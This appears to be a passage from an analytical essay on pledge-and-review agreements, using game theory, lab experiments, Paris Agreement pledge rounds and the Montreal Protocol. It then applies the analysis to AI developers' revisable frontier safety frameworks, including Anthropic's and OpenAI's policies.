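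Trade measures impose a more tangible cost. Nordhaus proposed a club tariff against countries that stay out, and a similar tariff could apply to members that cheat. However, in a 2024 chapter, Harstad describes economic sanctions as often ineffective and costly to the countries that impose them, so the threat to maintain them for years is hard to believe. He thinks access to markets may be one of the few rewards available.

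Each party could also pay a deposit in advance and get it back, with interest, if it complies. In the example, the deposit would have to exceed 0.43 if a cheater lost it immediately, or about 0.85 if the loss came one period later. Nobody would have to make a sacrifice to punish a cheater, because the cheater would already have handed over the money. But someone independent would have to hold the deposits and decide who has complied, which brings back a limited form of outside enforcer. Governments would also have to find the money, and Harstad doubts that they often have it to spare for international payments.

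### Investments that reduce the temptation

Parties can also make cheating less profitable in advance. Harstad, Lancia and Russo (2019), in *Compliance Technology and Self-Enforcing Agreements*, study a game in which countries invest in technology in each period and then choose high or low emissions. A country that chooses high emissions gains for one period before the others can respond. If countries are patient enough, the efficient outcome is self-enforcing. Harstad, Lancia and Russo look for the best agreement when countries are not that patient.

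In that case, countries should invest more in green technology than would otherwise be efficient. A country with plenty of wind and solar power gains less from burning extra coal, so its promise not to burn it is easier to believe. Countries should invest less than the efficient amount in "brown" technology, such as drilling equipment, because it makes pollution more rewarding. They should also invest less in adaptation, such as sea walls, because a country protected from climate damage has less reason to restrain its emissions. Harstad and colleagues call this result about adaptation their most controversial.

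These requirements should be strictest for the countries that are least keen on the agreement, such as those that suffer little from climate change. Negotiators usually try to keep such countries in by asking less of them. That may be enough to make them join, since a country will join if it gains anything from cooperation. But it will keep its pledge only if it gains more from cooperation than from a period of free riding. Asking a reluctant country to build more wind farms may therefore make its emissions pledge more reliable, although it also makes joining less attractive.

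Extra green capacity can also backfire by making a country's threat to punish cheating less credible. The punishment in these models is a return to polluting, and a country with abundant clean energy has little reason to do that. Harstad, Lancia and Russo (2021), in *Prices vs. Quantities for Self-Enforcing Agreements*, find that an agreement to cap emissions may have to discourage investment for this reason. According to the 2024 chapter, overinvestment is the right remedy when green capacity is expensive, because countries are then most tempted to cheat on emissions. When capacity is cheap and countries rely on it heavily, they are most tempted to cheat on the investments themselves, so the agreement has to require less investment.

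The approach is useful when monitoring is poor. Shorter punishments are enough because the parties are less tempted to break their pledges, and Harstad, Lancia and Russo (2015) add that the parties are also less likely to trigger a punishment. This matters because a long punishment triggered by mistake hurts everyone. But the parties must be able to observe one another's investments and agree on them, and both Kyoto and Paris left decisions about technology to each government.

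### What a high compliance rate shows

In the early 1990s, a group of scholars argued that the focus on punishment was misplaced. Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, two leading figures in the group, held that states generally comply with treaties and that enforcement has little to do with it. They argued that when a state falls short, the usual reasons are an ambiguous treaty, a lack of administrative capacity, or social and economic changes beyond its control. They wanted the parties to treat a shortfall as "a problem to be solved by mutual consultation and analysis", and recommended better ways of settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more transparency.

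Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, named this group the managerial school. They accepted its finding that compliance is high but rejected the conclusion that enforcement is unimportant. States choose which treaties to sign and rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break. A high compliance rate may mean only that the treaties required little.

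Downs and colleagues compare this to a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75%. She hears equally few mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestra with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier pieces, so she would have to take the difficulty of the music into account. The equivalent for a treaty is what they call depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

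In a model of two countries that would each charge a 100% tariff without an agreement, deeper tariff cuts need the threat of longer punishments. With a discount factor of 0.95, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% needs a threat of only two periods of punishment, but even endless punishment cannot support a cut of more than about 37%. This limit is much tighter than in the climate example, where a discount factor of 0.9 was enough to support the efficient pledges. The amount of cooperation a threat can sustain evidently depends on how fast the temptation to break the agreement grows as the cuts deepen, which differs from one problem to another.

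Chayes and Chayes still have good arguments against relying on sanctions. Sanctions are expensive, and they work best when powerful countries use them against weak ones, which makes them look illegitimate. Retaliation can also provoke more retaliation and lose a government the cooperation of a country whose help it will need later. Ronald Mitchell, another member of the school, pointed out that a country that responds to a violation by breaking the treaty itself also hurts the parties that complied. Chayes and Chayes also argued that transparency can deter cheating even without sanctions, because a government that expects to be caught has less to gain from it.

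Finding that most violations are unintentional doesn't show whether the threat of punishment is what keeps parties compliant. In Harstad's model, nobody cheats on purpose when the threat is strong enough. If occasional accidents were added to the model, they would be the only violations. An observer would see high compliance, few punishments and only innocent failures, even though the threat was keeping everyone honest. The record would look the same if the treaty required almost nothing and there were no threat.

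Downs and colleagues are therefore more convincing about what compliance rates can show. Their claim that deeper cooperation will need stronger enforcement is harder to establish, because it depends on estimating what states would have done without the treaty. They suggest basing the estimate on the situation when the states signed, or on the trend before that, and admit that both are crude. Applied to pledge-and-review, their warning is almost a restatement of Proposition 5. Harstad considers it an advantage of the procedure that governments will keep modest pledges that have no legal force. For Downs and colleagues, a good record on such pledges would be unsurprising, and would be little evidence of whether the same governments would keep demanding ones.

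### Breaking a pledge and replacing it

A government that finds its pledge too burdensome can breach it while it is in force, or wait for the next review and submit a weaker one, which is downward revision. Proposition 5 shows only that a party will carry out its current pledge. The threat against breach does not stop the party from lawfully pledging less at the next review.

Later Paris pledges face no approval vote, so only the other countries' later responses can deter a weak one. Suppose they respond only at the following review. In the three-period example with *w* = 1/2, a country that pledges nothing beyond its default still benefits from the other's pledge for three periods. Its payoff is 1.29, compared with 1.11 from continuing to cooperate and 0.95 from a breach. The country would therefore not break its pledge, but it would replace it with an empty one. Such a revision is deterred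 only up to *w* = 2*δ*<sup>T</sup>, which is 0.25 here, compared with 0.71 for a breach.

More patient countries would pass this test too. With annual discounting of 5% and a five-year round, the limit is about 1.6. But that calculation assumes the others would end cooperation over a revision the rules allow. They may well not, because a lawful revision gives them no obvious moment to act and no agreed violation to cite. If they never respond, the country in the example gets 1.47 by pledging nothing. It then does better with a weaker pledge, however patient it is. Similarly, a law that makes a company follow its own published policy still lets the company weaken its commitments if it may rewrite the policy.

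A rule against weaker pledges would itself need enforcing. Someone would have to establish that a new pledge is weaker, which is difficult if a government changes the base year or replaces an emissions cut with a target for renewable energy. Comparing the headline numbers isn't enough. In the example of rising pledges, a country's effort was 1.68 in the first round, and its default at the start of the second was 4.41. It could stop doing anything beyond its default and still report that its effort had more than doubled. A reviewer would have to estimate the default and have the authority to overrule the government's own account of it.

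The penalty would also have to depend on the offence. A breach saves a country the cost of its pledge only until the others respond, whereas an unanswered revision saves that cost in every later round. In the example, deterring a revision therefore takes a penalty of about 0.37, while deterring a breach takes none. The rule should probably excuse a government whose costs have risen through no fault of its own, because otherwise governments will start with lower pledges to be safe, but someone then has to judge whether each excuse is valid.

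A strict ban on lowering pledges would also hinder its own enforcement. When one party does less, the others usually punish it by doing less too, which the ban would forbid. They would need an exemption that lets them lower their pledges in response, or a different penalty, such as a tariff or a lost deposit. That penalty would also have to apply to parties that leave, or a government that wanted to weaken its pledge could withdraw, as Canada did.

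## What reviews have changed in experiments and in climate treaties

The Paris Agreement relies on exposure to push governments, which may do more if everyone can see how little they have promised or done. It has no tariffs, deposits or other penalties for missing or weakening a pledge. Economists have tested the effect of exposure on students playing for small sums, and governments have now been through three rounds of Paris pledges.

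### Players who grade one another

Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, put 195 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of five. Each player had 5 black chips worth €0.10 each and 15 red chips worth €1 each, and chose how many to contribute. Every chip contributed returned €0.05 to each member of the group. A catastrophe that would cost each member €20 was certain if the group contributed 50 chips or fewer. Each chip above 50 lowered the risk by two percentage points, so contributing all 100 eliminated it.

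Above 50 chips, another red chip is worth €0.45 to each player, €0.05 directly and €0.40 in reduced risk. It costs its owner €1, so a selfish player keeps it, although the five players together would gain €2.25. If everyone keeps all their chips, each player ends up with €14.50, compared with €24 if everyone contributes everything. (Both figures include a fixed €19 that most players received at the start.)

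The players first proposed targets for the group, and the median proposal became the target. They then made pledges and contributed in two stages. The target and pledges were not binding, but everyone could see what the others had pledged and given. In three of the four treatments, players also graded one another on the German school scale, from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), either after the pledges, between the two contribution stages or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's earnings.

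Grading led players to propose higher targets and pledge more. Without grading, they proposed a target of about 79 chips on average. Grading after the pledges or at the end raised this by about 13 chips. But players did not contribute much of the extra amount they pledged. Each additional chip pledged went with only about 0.3 of an additional chip contributed. What players expected from the rest of the group mattered more. Contributions were 19% higher than in the ungraded game when grading came at the end, and the other two grading treatments made no detectable difference.

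Barrett and Dannenberg call the effect on contributions relatively small, but their figures can be read more generously. Grading at the end cut the average risk of catastrophe from 84% to 62%, which is worth €4.40 to each player before subtracting the cost of the extra chips. However, each treatment had only nine or ten groups, and contributions under the final review ranged from 25 chips to 95. A difference of this size would arise by chance about one time in nine, so the experiment neither establishes nor rules out a useful effect.

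When players could see only pledges, they gave better grades to those who had pledged more. Once they could see the first contributions, pledges no longer affected the grades. At the end, if two players had contributed the same amount, the one who had pledged more got a worse grade. A review held before anyone has acted therefore rewards high pledges, while a later review can punish them. Players also graded themselves more leniently than their peers did, with an average of 2.4 against 3.6 at the end.

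Reviews did little to restrain free riders. Six of the 39 groups contributed 50 chips or fewer. These groups had an average of more than 1.5 members, out of five, who gave almost nothing in the first stage, and the other members responded by giving less in the second. The 11 groups that reached 75 chips had almost no members who gave so little in the first stage.

### When effort costs some players more

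All of these players had the same chips, so a grader could compare contributions directly. Governments face different costs and often don't know them when they pledge. Koch and Lange (2026), in *Making and breaking promises*, added both complications to a similar game. Without a review, players who were unsure of their costs made cautious pledges, and the uncertainty could also affect what they later contributed. A review raised pledges but did not reliably raise contributions. If costs were uncertain when players pledged, the review helped only in groups whose members all had the same costs.

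The grades may explain this. Players graded one another mainly on the size of their contributions, which benefited the grader, and tended to ignore what those contributions cost. Players with low costs could therefore get better grades than players who had sacrificed more. A fair review would take costs into account, but peers with a stake in the outcome seem to be bad at this. Expert reviewers might do better, but the Paris rules give them little authority to judge whether a pledge is ambitious.

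### High compliance and no effect

*Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* (Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim, 2025) reports a game in which 371 participants in Singapore produced something harmful instead of contributing to something good. In groups of three, each player chose to produce between 0 and 40 units per round and earned 12 units of experimental money for each, unless a disaster wiped out that round's earnings. The risk of a disaster was (*Q*/100)², where *Q* was the group's total production. Selfish players would be expected to produce 25.8 units each, which gives a 60% risk. The group would earn the most if each player produced 19.2 units, which lowers the risk to 33% and raises expected earnings by about a quarter.

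After three ordinary rounds, some groups could make pledges, each lasting three rounds. A majority had to approve the set of pledges, and each player then decided whether to join. In some of these groups, a joiner who produced more than they had pledged paid a penalty of 8 for each excess unit. Some groups also held a reputation contest, in which players moved points from one partner to the other after each round. The overall winner had a tree planted in their name.

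| Treatment | Average production | Average pledge | Joined | Pledged less than they used to produce | Kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 23.5 | – | – | – | – |
| Reputation contest only | 23.2 | – | – | – | – |
| Pledges | 23.6 | 25.4 | 85% | 33% | 90% |
| Pledges and contest | 23.5 | 25.7 | 89% | 16% | 94% |
| Pledges and penalties | 24.0 | 26.3 | 80% | 19% | 98% |
| All three | 23.6 | 26.0 | 67% | 13% | 96% |

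Production was practically the same across all conditions, with or without an agreement. Most players joined and nearly all of them kept their pledges, but the average pledge allowed more production than players without an agreement chose. Downs and colleagues warned that high compliance may only mean that a treaty requires little. The researchers could check for this because they had comparison groups with no agreement.

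If everyone had joined and pledged 19.2 units, the penalty would have been large enough to produce the best outcome for the group. It failed because players could avoid it by staying out or pledging little. It improved compliance, but there was hardly any non-compliance to deter.

The reputation contest may have made pledges less ambitious. The share of joiners who pledged to produce less than before was half as large with the contest as without it, although this difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, by contrast, reviews raised pledges. One difference is that their players first set a group target, which grading pushed up. In the Singapore experiment, players earned reputation points for producing less but not for pledging to do so. An ambitious pledge therefore gained them nothing, and their partners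 could hold it against them if they broke it.

### One number for everyone

Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*, kept the pledges but changed what they applied to. Their 500 participants in Munich negotiated in groups of four over investments in a shared project. In the main experiment, players differed in how much money they had and how much they benefited from the project. They could stay out of the talks, and those who took part had three minutes to make proposals under one of three rules:

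- Under individual commitments, each player named only their own investment, as in Paris.
- Under a complex common commitment, players had to agree unanimously on a package with a separate number for each of them, as governments attempted at Kyoto.
- Under a uniform common commitment, each player proposed one minimum for everybody, and the lowest proposal applied to all who took part.

The two-country example shows why the uniform rule should work. Suppose the lower of two proposals for extra effort, *x*, binds both countries. Each then gains *x* − *x*²/2, which is highest at the efficient level of 1. A has nothing to gain by proposing less, because B's effort would fall too. A also takes no risk by proposing 1, because it never has to do more than B.

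The table gives average commitments and investments as a percentage of the efficient level, counting players who stayed out.

| | Individual | Complex | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments, enforced | 40 | 33 | 73 |
| Investments, enforced | 45 | 48 | 83 |
| Commitments, not enforced | 65 | 25 | 78 |
| Investments, not enforced | 34 | 34 | 52 |

Players invested more under an unenforced uniform commitment than under either of the other rules with enforcement. Under individual commitments, they promised much more but invested less when their promises were not binding. A rise in pledges can therefore mean that nobody expects to have to keep them.

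The complex package did badly because only 43% of negotiations ended in agreement, though players who reached one committed to 87% of the efficient level. When all four players were alike, the package did as well as the uniform minimum, since an equal split was the obvious deal. The theory uses the Nash bargaining solution as its standard of ambition and assumes that the parties reach it. If they fail more than half the time, the disadvantage of modest individual pledges is smaller than the theory suggests.

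*A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations* (Hofmann, Kyriacou and Schmidt, 2022) reports an experiment closer to real diplomacy. Students at six universities in Germany and Switzerland spent a day representing ten countries in two committees. One committee negotiated a shared goal with individual commitments, and the other negotiated a single carbon price. Across 2030, 2040 and 2050, the individual commitments reduced emissions by an average of about 5%, and the carbon price reduced them by about 20%. Both committees let emissions rise until 2030, and the difference between their results was statistically significant only for 2050. The individual commitments also fell well short of the goals that the same delegates had just approved.

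More countries supported the carbon price (93%) than the individual commitments (80%). In Munich, participation was about the same under both rules. In Harstad's membership model, weaker terms attract more members. Neither experiment showed this, but the effect would be hard to see with only four or ten parties. The student delegates also knew that a border tax would accompany the carbon price, so countries such as Russia and Saudi Arabia had a reason to join and argue for a low price. Six conferences are too few to separate the effect of the common price from that of the tax.

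### Why the experiments disagree

In Lippert and Tremewan's experiment, pledging followed by a vote more than doubled what players gained from cooperation, but in the Singapore experiment it achieved nothing. The most likely explanation is that players in Singapore could do less about a low pledge. Lippert and Tremewan gave each of two players a veto, and accepted pledges took effect automatically. In Singapore, it took two of the three players to reject a set of pledges, and any player could still refuse to join afterwards. Harstad's theory gives little reason to expect ambitious pledges under the Singapore rules, because a single dissatisfied partner could not block a low pledge.

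The effect of pledges also depends on the kind of problem. Carlsson, Ek and Lange found in *One bad apple spoils the barrel* that non-binding pledges made groups more likely to reach a threshold for providing a public good, even when members didn't know exactly what it was. Pledges helped most when the result depended on the smallest contribution. In such a game, giving more than the least generous member is a waste, so players mainly need to know what the others intend. In most of the other experiments, a selfish player gives little or nothing whatever the others do, so knowing their intentions makes no difference.

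The number of rounds could explain some of the remaining difference. Barrett and Dannenberg's groups played once for real after three practice rounds, while players in Singapore had 15 rounds to get used to being judged. In earlier work that Del Ponte and colleagues review, disapproval without a fine sometimes raised contributions, but the effect soon wore off.

### Voters as the audience for a review

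A bad grade from a fellow student does not closely resemble the pressure that is supposed to make the Paris reviews work. Keohane and Oppenheimer expected this pressure to come from within the major countries, so it matters whether foreign criticism changes what voters want.

In *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance with International Agreements*, Tingley and Tomz (2022) used survey experiments on national samples of Americans and found that criticism from foreign countries increased support for complying with the Paris Agreement. Criticism was more effective when the government had done part of what it promised than when it had done all or none of it. The government could weaken the effect by defending itself. Criticism from allies was not significantly more effective than criticism from other countries. Democrats responded more than Republicans.

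This is encouraging for pledge-and-review, since partial compliance is probably the usual case. But the studies measured people's opinions immediately after they read a short text, not votes or emissions. An earlier survey by the same two researchers also found that Americans preferred pledges that neither over-promise nor under-promise, so public opinion may not push a government towards the most ambitious target.

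Dannenberg, Lumkowsky, Carlton and Victor (2023), in *Naming and shaming as a strategy for enforcing the Paris Agreement*, asked experts in climate diplomacy and science where they expected criticism to work. The experts thought it would be most effective in countries with good political institutions, strong public concern about climate change and ambitious, credible pledges. These are opinions, not measured effects, but they come from people with direct experience of the process. If they are right, criticism has less influence on governments with weak or doubtful pledges, where it is needed more.

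### Three rounds of Paris pledges

Governments have become less punctual in submitting their climate pledges. The table shows how many parties had submitted pledges by the main deadline in each round, and how much warming the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) expected by 2100 if every party kept its pledges.

| Round | Parties on time | Projected warming if pledges are met |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 147 (by October 2015) | 3–3.5°C |
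| 2020–21 | 75 (by December 2020) | 2.7°C |
| 2025 | 60 (by September 2025) | 2.3–2.5°C in the 2025 report, 2.6°C in the 2026 report |

The first two counts come from the UNFCCC secretariat. The third, from Health Policy Watch's *World on track for 2.8C warming as Paris Agreement overshoot now inevitable*, includes targets that governments had announced but not yet submitted. The counts may also treat the European Union's joint pledge differently, so they are only roughly comparable. The pandemic explains some of the delay in 2020, and about 150 parties had filed by the following November. No comparable disruption explains the delay in the third round, when fewer than 15 parties met the original deadline of February 2025. The 60 that had submitted or announced targets by September accounted for about 63% of world emissions.

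Warming estimates have improved with each round of pledges, which is consistent with a ratchet, but not all of the third round's improvement came from the pledges. According to UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025), the new pledges lowered the projection from between 2.6 and 2.8°C to between 2.3 and 2.5°C. Changes in method accounted for 0.1°C of the improvement, and UNEP expected the American withdrawal to cancel another 0.1°C. The projection for current policies also fell by 0.3°C, from 3.1 to 2.8°C, so the improvement was not specific to the pledges.

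The gain disappeared a year later, when the 2026 report projected 2.6°C of warming if governments meet their pledges. Anne Olhoff, one of the report's authors, attributed the deterioration to the American withdrawal and to higher estimates of past emissions, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026). Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), an independent assessment published in November, also concludes that the third round made no meaningful difference, as its estimate of warming under the 2030 and 2035 targets stayed at 2.6°C.

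The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026. It had first left in November 2020 and rejoined three months later under a new president. The same month as the second exit, President Trump also announced that the country would leave the UNFCCC, a withdrawal that takes effect a year after formal notice. Climate Action Tracker estimates that removing the American targets adds only 0.06 to 0.07°C to projected warming. This figure covers only the missing pledges and would not include any effect on other governments' decisions.

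The gap between what governments have pledged and what their policies will deliver narrowed in the 2026 report. According to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), the main reason is that UNEP replaced the American pledge with the country's current policies after the withdrawal. Without this change, there was little overall progress. Kyoto's record of full compliance similarly depended on leaving out Canada after it withdrew.

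### Pledges, policies and technology

The difference between projected warming under current policies and under the pledges roughly indicates how much the pledges add. This comparison uses current policies as the baseline, although earlier pledges may have led to some of those policies.

| Projected warming by 2100 | UNEP, October 2026 | Climate Action Tracker, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Current policies | 2.8°C | 2.7°C |
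| Pledges for 2030 and 2035 also met | 2.6°C | 2.6°C |
| Long-term targets, such as net zero, also met | 2.1°C | 2.1°C |

Pledges for the next decade reduce projected warming by 0.1 or 0.2°C, and targets for later decades reduce it by another 0.5°C. Most of the promised improvement therefore depends on future governments. If a government's target would allow more emissions than its current policies will produce, Climate Action Tracker ignores the target and bases its projection on the policies.

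UNEP calculates that the pledges would cut emissions from 2025 levels by 5 to 8% by 2030 and 11 to 15% by 2035. The path that exceeds 1.5°C by the least requires cuts of 18% and 45% by the same years.

The Paris Agreement's record looks better over a longer period. In late 2015, Climate Action Tracker expected about 3.6°C of warming under the policies then in place and 2.7°C if governments met their first pledges. In the eleven years since, its estimate for policies has fallen by about 0.9°C and its estimate for near-term pledges by about 0.1°C. Its methods have changed over that time, but the difference between the two declines is large. Policies have largely caught up with the first round of pledges, but later rounds have hardly been more ambitious.

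This could mean that governments worked to keep their first pledges, and that the Paris process is better at getting promises kept than at getting them raised. It could also mean that clean energy became cheap enough for governments to adopt regardless of their pledges. Climate Action Tracker reports that clean electricity met all the growth in world demand in 2025 and that China and India are building renewables at record speed. The two explanations are hard to separate, because targets create demand for clean technology and more demand can lower its cost. Gollier and Tirole expected pledge-and-review to weaken the incentive to develop clean technology, since inventors could not rely on the pledges, but renewable energy has still spread quickly.

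### The Montreal Protocol

The parties to the Montreal Protocol also review their commitments regularly, but they follow a common schedule instead of each setting their own. The schedule sets dates for phasing out each group of ozone-depleting substances, with later dates for developing countries. Expert panels report at least every four years on the science and the available substitutes, and the parties can then tighten the schedule together.

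When the parties to the Montreal Protocol revise the schedule for cutting a controlled substance, they try to reach consensus first. If they cannot, a two-thirds majority can decide, if it includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. The new schedule binds every party, even those that voted against it, and needs no further ratification. Adding a new substance takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In 1987 the parties agreed to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the century. In 1990 they decided to eliminate them by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for industrialised countries forward to 1996.

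This procedure avoids several problems of pledge-and-review. A government that accepts a stricter schedule knows that the others must follow it too, as under the uniform commitment in Munich. It isn't singled out for a tougher target because it performed well. It can't weaken its own target at the next review, and if it leaves the treaty, it faces the restrictions on trade with non-parties. Barrett and Dannenberg recommended more agreements of this type alongside Paris, and pointed to the talks then under way on an amendment to add hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a group of powerful greenhouse gases. The parties adopted the amendment a few months later.

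But CFCs were an easier problem than carbon dioxide. A small number of companies made them, substitutes appeared quickly, and rich countries paid developing countries for the cost of switching. The economists Murdoch and Sandler argued in 1997 that the early treaty mostly recorded what countries were already willing to do, because the cuts of the late 1980s were about what they would have made in their own interest. Even if that is right, it does not explain the much stricter schedules that followed. The case shows how hard it is to tell what a treaty achieved, even when the problem it addressed has largely gone away.

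### The missing comparison

UNEP credits the Paris Agreement with a key role in lowering projected warming, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025). As Barrett and Dannenberg point out, though, nobody can observe what emissions would have been without it. The simplest argument for the agreement's effect compares emissions growth before and after it. World emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). If they had kept growing at the earlier rate, they would now be about 9% (some five billion tonnes a year) higher.

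Very little of that difference can safely be credited to the Paris Agreement, because growth was already slowing before 2015, the pandemic interrupted it, and renewable energy became cheaper. Comparing outcomes with older projections is not much more reliable. A change of method moved UNEP's warming estimate by 0.1°C in a single year, as much as Climate Action Tracker estimates the current near-term pledges would achieve.

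Researchers would normally measure a treaty's effect by comparing members with non-members, but nearly every country has joined the Paris Agreement. The United States is the only large exception, and it is a poor comparison. Its emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, more than any other country's, as demand for electricity grew and coal power recovered, but it was still a party that year. The government that withdrew also opposed climate policy at home, so emissions might have risen just as much had the country stayed in.

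The record is more useful for testing narrower claims. The first global stocktake, in 2023, asked governments to revisit and strengthen their targets for 2030. By September 2025, only 13 countries, which together produce less than 1% of world emissions, had updated them, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP*, an article on that year's UNEP report. Even if the stocktake prompted all of these updates, it cannot have raised the 2030 targets by much. It might still have discouraged some governments from lowering their targets, which we can't tell from a count of revisions. The next stocktake is due in 2028.

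## Frontier safety frameworks as revisable pledges

AI developers began with a looser arrangement than the Paris Agreement, which gives governments a common date for renewing their pledges. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, each promising to publish its own safety framework. The leading developers have since revised their frameworks repeatedly. In February 2026 Anthropic, which had published the first such framework, withdrew its framework's central promise.

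### What the companies promised at Seoul

Britain and South Korea hosted the summit. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as companies from Europe, the Middle East and Asia such as Mistral AI, G42 and Naver. By February 2025, the official record, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), listed more signatories.

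Each company was to publish its framework before the next summit, in Paris. In it, the company would set the thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable and explain how it would keep risks below them. Each company also promised that, as a last resort, it would not develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below the thresholds.

The company decided almost everything else, including which dangers to test for, how to test for them and which safeguards were good enough, and nobody had to approve its choices. The last resort is less strict than it sounds, because the company sets the threshold and can move it.

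METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, keeps a public list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It shows 11 companies that have published a framework and seven signatories that have not, including Mistral AI, NVIDIA and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. The count of 11 is probably too low by now, because the list still includes the trial version of OpenAI's framework, which OpenAI replaced in April 2025, and several laws have since begun to require frameworks.

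### A procedure without a vote

The frameworks have most of the working parts of pledge-and-review, but each company operates them separately.

| Part | Paris Agreement | Frontier safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Nearly every government | About 20 companies that signed at Seoul or later |
| Pledge | A national contribution | A developer's own thresholds and safeguards |
| Review date | Every five years, for everyone | Whenever the developer chooses |
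| Reviewers | Technical experts and a global stocktake | The developer's staff, reviewers it selects, and outside groups with no formal role |
| Acceptance | Consensus on the original treaty, none for later pledges | None |

The last row matters most because no signatory can reject another's framework and force everyone to write new ones. In Harstad's bargaining game, the threat of rejection keeps pledges above the default, though by his Theorem 0 even a veto fails to do this if everyone knows how patient the others are. A developer that weakens its safeguards faces no such threat, so the weight on others is zero and each framework should settle near what its developer would do alone. This is an inference from Harstad's model, which he does not apply to AI companies.

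The inference needs care because a developer's default can include substantial safety work, since an accident would drive away customers and staff and damage its reputation. Unlike the countries in the two-country example, a developer also has a default that depends on its rivals. Suppose an extra month of testing is worth 2 to a developer. It loses 1 from the delay if its rivals are also testing, but 3 if they are releasing products, so it will test only if they do. One careless company can therefore lower the default for all the others, even if they care about safety as much as before.

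### How Anthropic and OpenAI change their frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains how the company tracks and prepares for capabilities that could cause severe harm. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how the company meets new laws in California and the European Union. When OpenAI (2026) published it in May 2026, the company called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes how OpenAI reviews the Frontier Governance Framework.

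| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Regular review | A report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and an outside check of its procedures about once a year | A formal assessment of the Governance Framework at least once a year |
| Who decides | The board approves changes that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Senior leaders can propose changes to the Governance Framework. Under the Preparedness Framework, management decides on safeguards with advice from an internal safety group |
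| Notice of changes | New text on or before the day it takes effect, with a list of differences | In April 2025, new text and an explanation on the same day |
| If a rival goes ahead | No promise to delay, unless Anthropic is clearly in the lead or its competitors are also safe | May adjust its requirements, if overall risk does not increase |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic, chooses some of the company's directors. The board and the Trust are the closest Anthropic has to parties that could object, but both are part of the company whose pledge they would be judging. The public may not see a weaker policy until the day it takes effect.

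Anthropic must publish its risk reports on a timetable, but its policy has no commitment period. The company may rewrite the policy at any time, and it issued five versions between February and July 2026. The frequent changes do not create a hold-up problem, because nobody negotiates them, but rivals cannot rely much on a promise that could change next month.

### Clauses about rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its risk framework allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, ensure that it doesn't increase overall risk, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

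That last condition gets easier to meet as other companies weaken their safeguards. Suppose a poorly protected model creates a 10% chance of a serious attack. A company that releases the only such model adds the whole 10%. If a rival's equally dangerous model is already available, attackers have little use for a second one, so releasing it adds almost nothing. Each company could therefore meet the condition honestly while safeguards weakened across the industry. OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's slows this decline but sets no minimum level of protection.

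Anthropic starts from the opposite end. It doesn't list the occasions on which it may relax. It lists those on which it will delay a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses its threshold for automating AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
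- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until it at least matches their overall reduction of risk.

A third commitment applies when a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will then make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

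These clauses don't cover the most likely case, in which a competitor is close behind and its safeguards are weak or hard to judge. The second clause also becomes harder to trigger as the number of competitors grows. If each of four competitors independently has an 80% chance of being able to show that its model is safe, the chance that all four can is only 41%. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases, but it could have done that without a policy.

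The clauses make the pledges partly conditional on one another, unlike those in ordinary pledge-and-review. But each company decides for itself whether the condition is met. Unlike in a package deal, B has no way to learn what specific improvement in A's safeguards would follow from a specific improvement in its own.

### Nine versions of one policy

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023. The table shows the direction of each revision, based on the changes Anthropic lists. AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are Anthropic's grades of protection, and ASL-3 is meant for models that could help people with basic technical training produce chemical or biological weapons.

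| Version | Main changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Allowed six months between full evaluations instead of three. Turned the threshold for autonomous replication into a prompt for more testing | Mixed |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes. Dropped the promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | Mixed |
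| 2.2, May 2025 | Excluded all sophisticated insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security must stop | Loosening |
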